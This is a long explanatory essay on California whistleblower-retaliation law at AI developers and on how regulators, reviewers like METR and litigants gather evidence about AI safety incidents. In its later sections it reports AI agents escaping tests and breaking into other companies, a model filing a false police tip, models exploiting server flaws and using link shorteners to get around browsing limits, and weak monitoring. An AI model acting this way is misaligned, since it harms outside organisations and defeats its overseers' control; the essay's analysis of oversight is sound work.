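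Pretext still matters as evidence. If a company gives a false reason for a dismissal, jurors may infer that it is hiding a worse one. The company will also struggle to prove that the false reason would have led to the dismissal anyway.

The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a nearly identical test. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a whistleblower must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal but need not prove "retaliatory intent", by which it meant something like ill will. Kruger had written that California's law does require retaliatory intent, but the two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Justice Samuel Alito explained in a concurring opinion, quoted by the law firm Ogletree, that a plaintiff must still show that the protected conduct was a reason for the decision. A manager who dismisses a safety engineer because her reports keep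 delaying launches has retaliated under either ruling, even if the manager likes her.

Courts still disagree about how small a contribution is enough. In 2025 an appeals court in New York ordered a new trial in Murray's case because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. Kruger quoted almost the same phrase with approval, so the threshold may be lower in California.

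### How the 90-day presumption applies

Since January 2024, California law has presumed retaliation in some cases when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected report. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) shows the presumption in section 98.6, a law against retaliation separate from section 1102.5. National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023), however, says the presumption was created by amending several sections, including 1102.5. Section 98.6 also covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects, so a whistleblower can probably use the presumption by suing under both.

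Someone who relies only on SB 53 has a weaker claim to it, because SB 53's protections are in a different chapter of the Labor Code. She could argue that section 98.6 also protects the use of any right the code gives her.

The presumption mostly helps a worker who has little evidence beyond the timing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), an analysis of an early version of the bill, explains that she would have to show only that the employer knew about her report and then acted against her within 90 days. The employer could answer with evidence of a legitimate reason. In the committee's example, an employer could still dismiss a worker caught stealing the day after complaining.

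The enacted wording does not settle who has the burden of proof after the employer answers. The bill's author said the employer would have to prove its reason, while the committee thought the worker would then have to prove that the reason was a pretext. A worker with other evidence may do better under section 1102.6, which does not require her to prove pretext and holds the company to a higher standard of proof.

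### An invented case

Suppose a California developer dismisses Dana, a safety engineer, after these events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Dana's appraisal rates her work above expectations |
| 20 February | She emails a planning document to an outside researcher without the required permission |
| 2 March | She tells a vice president in writing that the company skipped a biological test promised in its safety framework |
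| 12 March | The company starts to review her emails |
| 30 March | Investigators report the February email |
| 6 April | The vice president dismisses her |

The dismissal came 35 days after a report that the vice president had read, so Dana can use the presumption. Her case would be weaker if the review had started on 26 February, before she complained. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that an employer's going ahead with something it was already considering is not evidence of retaliation. A pay rise on 20 March would also weaken the inference, because a company that wanted to punish Dana would probably not have rewarded her first. The California Chamber of Commerce made this argument about pay rises when it opposed the presumption.

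The January appraisal would be strong evidence if the company said it had dismissed Dana for poor work. It is much weaker evidence against an accusation that she broke a rule, because a good engineer can still break rules.

Dana's lawyer would learn more from how the company treated other people. Suppose 12 colleagues sent similar documents outside the company without permission over the previous two years.

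| Colleagues dismissed | Share | If the company had to show "more likely than not" | California's "highly probable" standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 17% | Fails | Fails |
| 7 of 12 | 58% | Could succeed | Probably fails |
| 11 of 12 | 92% | Probably succeeds | Could succeed |

In the middle row, the outcome of the case depends on the higher standard. Courts do not convert these standards into percentages, and 12 people are a small sample. The company could also argue that the colleagues it spared had sent less sensitive documents or had immediately admitted what they did.

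Changing explanations would help Dana with both parts of the test. Suppose the vice president told her on 6 April that the company no longer needed her job, its lawyers cited the email in May, and the company then told the court that her work was poor. Jurors could reasonably disbelieve all three explanations. But a company that first cites "a policy breach" and later supplies the details has not changed its story. Managers often say little at a dismissal because lawyers tell them to.

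The investigation file could matter more than all of this. It should show who asked for the review, what that person knew about Dana's report and what penalty the investigators recommended. If they proposed a warning and the vice president changed it to dismissal, the company would struggle to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Its case would be stronger if another executive, who knew nothing of her report, had made the decision. Even then, the company could be liable if the vice president had started the process in order to get rid of her. A California appeal court accepted that theory in *Reeves v. Safeway Stores* (2004).

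The investigators might also have been wrong about the email. In discrimination cases, California courts ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason, and a company would argue for the same approach here. It would be harder to accept that the company's belief was honest if the investigators never asked Dana for her side.

### Devin Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI and its owner SpaceX on 9 June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, gives only his side. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No answer to the complaint or ruling on it is publicly known.

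Kim joined xAI in April 2024, was promoted that December and then reported to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. He says that in the same month he began complaining that the company gave safety too little money and attention. In January and July 2025 he warned that Grok, xAI's chatbot, might help people make bombs or biological weapons. In August he sent the legal department a report finding that Grok discriminated against some racial groups, and Ba received a copy. Kim alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and said that AI would "kill us all anyway".

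On Friday 12 September, Kim briefed Elon Musk on the work. Ba dismissed Kim the following Monday. Kim and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, had planned to demonstrate their findings to the company's leaders that week.

If those dates are right, the timing strongly favours Kim. The 90 days before his dismissal began in mid-June and include the July warning, the August report and the briefing. xAI could reply that Kim had been complaining since December without losing his job, and that it let him move full-time to the safety team in July. Kim's lawyers would answer that the planned demonstration would soon have shown his findings to the whole leadership.

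Ba's stated reason for the dismissal may be xAI's biggest problem. According to Kim, Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out". Kim's reports about discrimination came from that project, so xAI would have to show that Ba objected to poor work, such as missed deadlines or bad measurements, and not to results he did not want. Otherwise the reason would hardly be independent of the reports. Kim also alleges that xAI wanted to stop his shares from vesting. A second motive does not defeat his claim, and this one would not give xAI a legitimate reason for dismissing him.

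The evidence that Ba's explanation changed is weaker. Kim says Hendrycks called him that night and said that Ba kept giving new reasons. Kim did not hear Ba give them, so Hendrycks would need to testify. xAI's lawyers would suggest that Hendrycks is biased, because he runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president shortly before Kim sued. Messages that Ba sent at the time would be more convincing than Kim's or Hendrycks's memory.

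Kim portrays Musk as wanting proper safety tests and Ba as defying him. This account gives Ba a clear motive, but it also lets xAI argue that its most senior leader welcomed Kim's work. Kim says he asked Musk that evening for his job back and got no reply. xAI would normally be responsible for Ba's decision whether or not Musk agreed with it.

California's governor signed SB 53 two weeks after the dismissal, and it took effect in January 2026, so Kim cannot use its protection for warnings about catastrophic danger. He has to show that he reasonably believed xAI was breaking some other law. One statute he cites bans giving weapons instructions to a person known to be planning violence, and xAI would say it knew of no such user. His claim that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as unbiased seems to fit the August report better.

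### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to *Controversy swirls over ‘abrupt’ firing of OpenAI safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

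The three describe different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He considered that communication his job. Wang says the company told her she had accessed an executive's email. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

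OpenAI denies dismissing the three safety researchers over safety concerns. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called their conduct a breach of trust. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, but it has not said publicly which policies it means. *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the "pattern of misconduct" went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator.

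These statements are vague but fairly consistent, so they offer little evidence of a changing explanation. There could be a clearer conflict if OpenAI denied in court that METR had anything to do with Korbak's dismissal, because he says managers told him it did. The letter also mentions a rumour about a board-level memo, and its authors say OpenAI never put this accusation to them. Their lawyers could call the memo an afterthought if OpenAI relied on it later.

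The researchers would first have to identify a protected report. Their letter does not describe reporting a violation of law, and METR is a private group, so telling it about a danger would not be enough. Balesni may have the best candidate. He says he discussed his work on monitoring with directors and senior executives, and SB 53 can protect safety staff who warn their superiors about a catastrophic risk. He would need to show that he warned them about such a risk rather than just coordinating a project.

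Bot Mutiny notes that all three had called for AI companies to slow down or raised safety concerns on X in September. But according to their own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement on slowing automated AI development. OpenAI evidently did not dismiss all of them, so support for slowing down is unlikely to explain the dismissals by itself.

Documents could settle much of the factual dispute. The letter describes OpenAI as developing its rules on the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", while OpenAI calls its policies clear. Dated versions of those policies would show who is right. METR should have its own copies of what Korbak sent, and OpenAI's managers may have approved some of it. An IT ticket and a message to the executive could confirm Wang's account. OpenAI would then have to explain why it dismissed her for a mistake she had reported herself.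 None of the three is publicly known to have sued.

### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that she had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature for erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and doubted that the company could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

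The short gap between her objections and the dismissal helps her case, but OpenAI's reason is unrelated to the product, unlike Ba's alleged remark about Kim's project. Employers also have a legal duty to take discrimination complaints seriously, and if the man made one, the law protects him from retaliation.

The most useful evidence would be the date of the first complaint against her. OpenAI's account becomes much more plausible if the man complained before she objected to adult mode, and hers does if an executive who wanted the launch sought complaints after she objected. A court would also want to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other senior people over similar findings. She has not publicly filed a suit that would force the company to produce these records.

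### When the critic really did break a rule

The hardest cases involve someone who raised a concern and also broke a rule. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024 after accusing him of leaking information. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had removed anything sensitive from a planning document on safety and shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, and that colleagues often did the same.

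Aschenbrenner had also written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some directors and received a formal warning. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that his security concerns, including those he had taken to the board, did not lead to his departure.

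If a manager did tell him that, the remark would be close to direct proof of retaliation, because the manager would have admitted that the memo turned a warning into a dismissal. That admission would defeat any argument that the company would have dismissed him anyway. But he did not give this account under oath, and nobody has published a record of the meeting. He would also need to show that he reasonably believed the weak security broke a law. He is not publicly known to have sued. The time limit under section 1102.5 is generally three years, which would give him until about April 2027.

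Without such a remark, a case like his depends on selective enforcement, where the company punishes a critic for something it tolerates in others. *U.S. Supreme Court on Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* (2024) explains that Sarbanes-Oxley lets an employer defend itself by proving that it would have acted the same way toward an "otherwise identical employee" who had made no report. Aschenbrenner would be compared with people who did what he did, so his good work elsewhere would not help much. OpenAI could point to real differences between employees, for example if one misled investigators while others admitted their mistakes.

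How the company found the breach also matters. Suppose three minor rules have each been broken by 40% of staff, independently of one another. A thorough search of a randomly chosen employee's files then has a 78% chance of finding at least one breach (1 − 0.6³). If the company searches only its critics' files, its records will show many critics who broke rules and few other people who did, even if critics broke the rules no more often than anyone else.

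Courts have not always treated a search of this kind as retaliation. In *Koziara v. BNSF Railway* (2016), a railway worker reported an injury, and while investigating it the company discovered that he had taken used railway ties without permission. A federal appeals court overturned the jury verdict in his favor, reasoning that the injury report had led to the discovery but that the railway dismissed him for theft. A California whistleblower could argue that without her report, the company would not have searched, discovered anything or dismissed her. A company would reply that this reasoning lets anyone escape punishment by complaining before investigators arrive.

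The better answer probably depends on why the company searched. If Dana's report described a leak, the company had to check who had sent what to whom. It has more to explain if she reported a skipped test and it then reviewed her emails to outsiders. Breaches that a company finds after the dismissal cannot have caused it, but a court may reduce the worker's award because of them.

### Why a win does not prove the danger

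A jury in a retaliation case decides why the company dismissed someone. Kim needs only a reasonable belief that xAI was breaking the law, so he could win even if Grok could never have helped anyone make anthrax. But if xAI proved that it was about to dismiss him for something else, he could lose even if every warning was correct.

Retaliation is weak evidence that a warning was right. Managers might punish an employee because her report is accurate and could delay a launch, or because she is mistaken and has embarrassed them. Retaliating for either reason is unlawful if her report was protected.

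Later events can also mislead. In his legal complaint, Kim calls his concerns "remarkably prescient" because Grok went on to produce sexual images of real people, including minors, without their consent. The claim has some basis, because he had complained about safety resources after xAI released an image generator in December 2024. But his more detailed warnings were about weapons and racial bias, and the images do not show that he was right about either. They also do not help establish why Ba dismissed him nine months after he first complained.

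A retaliation suit can still uncover safety evidence. Kim's lawyers could request the August report, the tests behind it and Ba's messages about them, because those records are relevant to what Kim reasonably believed and what Ba wanted to stop. Someone else could use the same records in a case about whether Grok was dangerous.

### Arbitration, settlement and colleagues

Many employees' cases never reach a jury. *Defeating motions to compel arbitration* (McGinty, 2026) describes employers' requests to move employment cases to private arbitration as common. An arbitrator should apply the same two-step test, but hearings are usually private and an appeal is rarely possible, so the public may never learn what the investigation file contained. Kim has asked for a jury, but whether he gets one may depend on what he signed when he joined xAI.

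A worker can also complain to California's Labor Commissioner, who is not bound by private arbitration agreements. The legislator who wrote the 90-day bill said in 2023 that the commissioner's office had dismissed just over 90% of retaliation complaints, largely because workers had to prove an employer's motive without access to its records. The bill's presumption of retaliation should help workers prove motive, though some of the dismissed complaints were probably weak.

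A settlement may suit both sides. California restricts agreements that hide the facts of workplace harassment or discrimination, but those restrictions generally do not cover disputes about AI safety. The company can therefore pay the worker to keep quiet about the dismissal, as long as the worker remains free to report violations to the authorities. Colleagues would then see only that someone raised a concern, left and stopped talking about it.

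That may discourage them whether or not the dismissal was lawful. The Senate committee cited a survey in which more than 40% of California workers said that fear of dismissal or discipline had kept them from pushing for improvements at work. More than half of the workers who had reported a violation to their employer or an agency said that the employer retaliated. The survey was not about AI companies, and workers may see retaliation where a court would not. But colleagues decide whether to speak up based on what they believe happened.

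In the case of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, an OpenAI research leader told staff in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Staff cannot check that without knowing what the three did, and OpenAI has reasons to keep personnel matters private. It could still publish its rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. The researchers asked it to do so, and according to Bot Mutiny, the memo supported their recommendations. With written rules, the next person in Korbak's job would know what they may send METR, and a court could compare what that person sent with the rules.

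## Evidence gathered by regulators and outside reviewers

Public bodies can often obtain evidence without filing a lawsuit first or getting a company's consent, unlike METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face break-in. Many can order a company to hand over documents or answer questions under oath. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to make sure that it isn't. A private plaintiff has to state a valid legal claim before seeing the same files.

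### Incident reports under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of those definitions.

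| Critical safety incident | Does the July break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage from one cyberattack | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Arguable |

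The last definition is the closest fit, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not attempts to escape the company's own controls. But the state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

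The public cannot read the reports developers file, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the agency must publish an annual summary without company names. Readers might learn that developers reported three incidents, but not which developers or models were involved. Officials can share the full reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government.

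SB 53 gives the emergency agency no power to inspect a company or test a model. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation and apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so. The attorney general can use a general state power to subpoena records and question witnesses before suing.

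The maximum penalty is a weak deterrent. If one in five hidden incidents were eventually discovered, the expected penalty for hiding one would be at most $200,000. Keeping reports confidential partly makes up for this, because a company has less to lose by filing a report that competitors and customers never see.

The law creates other records that could be useful in later lawsuits. Large developers must send the agency summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. A developer that blacks out part of a document it has to publish must keep the full version for five years, and a plaintiff could request that version in discovery.

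A large developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework, so it matters which document counts as the framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on models used internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Calvin is right, California can enforce less than a reader of Anthropic's main safety policy might expect.

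No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. California's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The table compares California's and New York's rules with the EU's AI Act.

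| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
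| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model directly, ask for source code and appoint independent experts. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's limit for one violation.

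These powers might not have covered the July break-in. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI did not plan to release the research model behind most of the activity. The break-in also happened about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted channel through which insiders can report breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Even a tip that no court would accept as evidence could be useful, because an employee who names a file and a date tells officials exactly what to demand. The AI Office is not publicly known to have fined a frontier developer.

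### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The FTC asked how they test for harm before release and monitor it afterwards. The Raines need similar information about ChatGPT.

For its chatbot study, the FTC used a power that lets it examine an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to answer, but the FTC must protect their trade secrets and often publishes only combined findings. Its similar study of social media began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. A family that waited that long for results could miss the deadline for its own suit. No enforcement case based on the chatbot study is publicly known.

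### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged the company's plan to reorganise its business. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can order the company to halt a release, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. Those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security matters, not shareholders' profits.

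These conditions could make competitive pressure easier to use as evidence. If OpenAI's minutes showed a director mentioning lost sales while discussing a safety delay, the remark could suggest a broken commitment, whereas at most companies it would be part of a director's job. But the relevant condition applies to directors, and OpenAI's chief executive usually makes the release decision, so an investigator would also need to know whether the dispute reached the board or the committee. Neither attorney general is publicly known to have found a breach of the conditions.

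### Questions from Congress

On 10 August 2026, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counted 29 signatures on the letter to OpenAI, led by Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, and 22 on the letter to Anthropic. The lawmakers asked how OpenAI had monitored its agents, whether any had evaded its controls, and what Anthropic had changed since its agents broke into three companies. They also called for hearings.

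The companies could have ignored the letters. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but the signatories were in the minority and did not control any committees. The federal law against lying to Congress covers inquiries that a committee has authorised, so it might not cover a reply to individual members.

Voluntary answers can also mislead without being false. Mowshowitz quotes Calvin's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, but that does not explain why the models attacked what they found there. Members of Congress needed the transcripts to judge Anthropic's interpretation.

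### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police found out 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

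The tip did no known damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. This is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, because the police could check a record the company did not control.

Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or access token, and used link shorteners to get around browsing limits. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access for its internal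 evaluations.

Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The precaution is reasonable, but it stops outsiders from checking most of the cases the way the Philadelphia police checked theirs.

None of SB 53's four definitions of a reportable incident covers a false police tip, so the delay did not break the law's reporting deadline. Even for incidents the law does cover, the 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that searches its records slowly can report long after the incident and still comply.

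In an earlier case, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July and found three break-ins at other organisations, but missed a fourth that had happened in January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Without the outside review, the January break-in might have stayed hidden for longer.

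The UK AI Security Institute was quicker to disclose the unauthorised actions in its own July tests, publishing its report on 4 August, according to Anthropic.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic has given it private material and invited it to criticise the company's risk reports. METR's access has varied, which affects how much weight its conclusions deserve.

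| Review | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated research in the February risk report | The report and some other private material | The report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low |
| 20 October 2026, on misalignment in the August report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | The risk was probably low, but the evidence was inadequate |
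| 5 November 2026, on automated research in the August report | The private report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected to the argument Anthropic had published, which is different from finding that a model was dangerous.

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a classifier used against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the 186-page document, covers both.

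In October, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess agreed with the new rating, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

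METR says that Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact that review, and that Anthropic's comments changed some wording and improved a method but did not change any conclusion. Anthropic's restraint makes the review more credible, but the company might not act the same way if a review found a serious danger.

METR had much more access for the November work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought Anthropic's report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That judgment is well short of a finding that Anthropic broke its policy. Five days later, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it had met its threshold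 for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing.

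The explanation is credible, since details of how to speed up AI research are valuable to competitors and publishing them could intensify the race. But METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might interpret it differently cannot see it. METR had been more comfortable with the redactions in 2025, when it compared the full and public drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* and judged the omissions justified on balance.

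### How independent is an invited reviewer?

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff access similar to an employee's (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Six people received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

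Amodei compared such reviewers to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, while a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and was too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify a reviewer who had lived with or dated someone at the company under review.

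The objection is stronger as a warning about the future than as an explanation of METR's work so far. METR called its host's evidence "far from adequate", which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But a company might tolerate criticism from a reviewer that concludes "the risk is low", then give it less access if that conclusion changed. A law that required access and let someone other than the company choose the reviewer would reduce that problem.

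An independent auditor would still lack a reliable test for misalignment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify. For example, an auditor can confirm a company's reported score on an alignment test but still not know whether the model is safer, because training may only have taught it to do well on the test. Cotra's objection applies less to simpler records, such as whether monitors were running on a given day.

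### What each source can reach

A regulator, an invited reviewer and a litigant can examine the same incident and come away with different evidence.

| | Regulator | Invited reviewer | Litigant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | A reporting law, subpoena or order | The company's consent | Discovery, usually after a claim survives a motion to dismiss |
| Technical expertise | Often limited, though it can hire experts | Usually high | Depends on the experts it can afford |
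| Limits on publication | Confidentiality laws | The agreement with the company | Protective orders and settlements |
| What it may miss | Events outside its legal powers | Whatever the company withholds | Anything unrelated to the claim |

The UK AI Security Institute is a public body with technical staff, but developers give it access voluntarily. eWeek reported that Anthropic kept its latest Claude model out of the institute's pre-release testing. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can compel access and appoint outside experts.

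These bodies can also help one another. A METR review could lead the attorney general to subpoena the material that Anthropic removed, and a whistleblower could tell a regulator which files METR never saw. A family's lawyers could use a regulator's published findings to decide which records to demand.

### Using the findings in court

Official findings are easier to admit as evidence than most outside reports. Federal courts make an exception to the hearsay rule for factual findings from an authorised government investigation, unless there is reason to distrust them. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), a case about a Navy crash report, the Supreme Court held that the exception also covers conclusions based on those facts. A federal jury might therefore hear an agency's finding that a developer skipped a test. An attorney general's complaint would not qualify, because it contains allegations,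 not findings. California's exception is narrower and mostly covers officials' records of what they observed themselves, not conclusions they drew from other people's accounts.

Legislators can keep official reports out of court, as Congress did when it barred plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages. SB 53 contains no such ban. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, so journalists can't obtain them that way, but the exemption would not by itself prevent a judge from ordering a developer to produce its own copy.

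METR is a private organisation, so the exception for official findings does not cover its reviews. A plaintiff could still offer a review to show that a lab had notice of a problem. If monitoring failed in November, for example, Anthropic would have difficulty claiming that nobody had warned it, because it received METR's criticism in October. To prove that the monitoring was weak, the plaintiff would probably need METR's staff to testify and would have to satisfy the judge that their methods were reliable. The plaintiff could also subpoena METR's files.

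In 2012 the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government cannot then withhold them from private plaintiffs. A company that shares a lawyer's memo with METR could likewise lose the right to withhold it. Anthropic therefore has a reason to give METR test results but not legal advice about them, even if the advice explains why managers accepted a risk.

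A regulator that wins at trial can help private plaintiffs much more. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Securities and Exchange Commission had already proved in court that a company's statement to shareholders was misleading. The Supreme Court held that a judge could stop the company from disputing the point again when a shareholder sued. If California proved that OpenAI had misled the public about its monitoring, other plaintiffs might not have to prove it themselves. They would still have to prove their own losses, and they would get no such help if OpenAI settled with the state without admitting fault.
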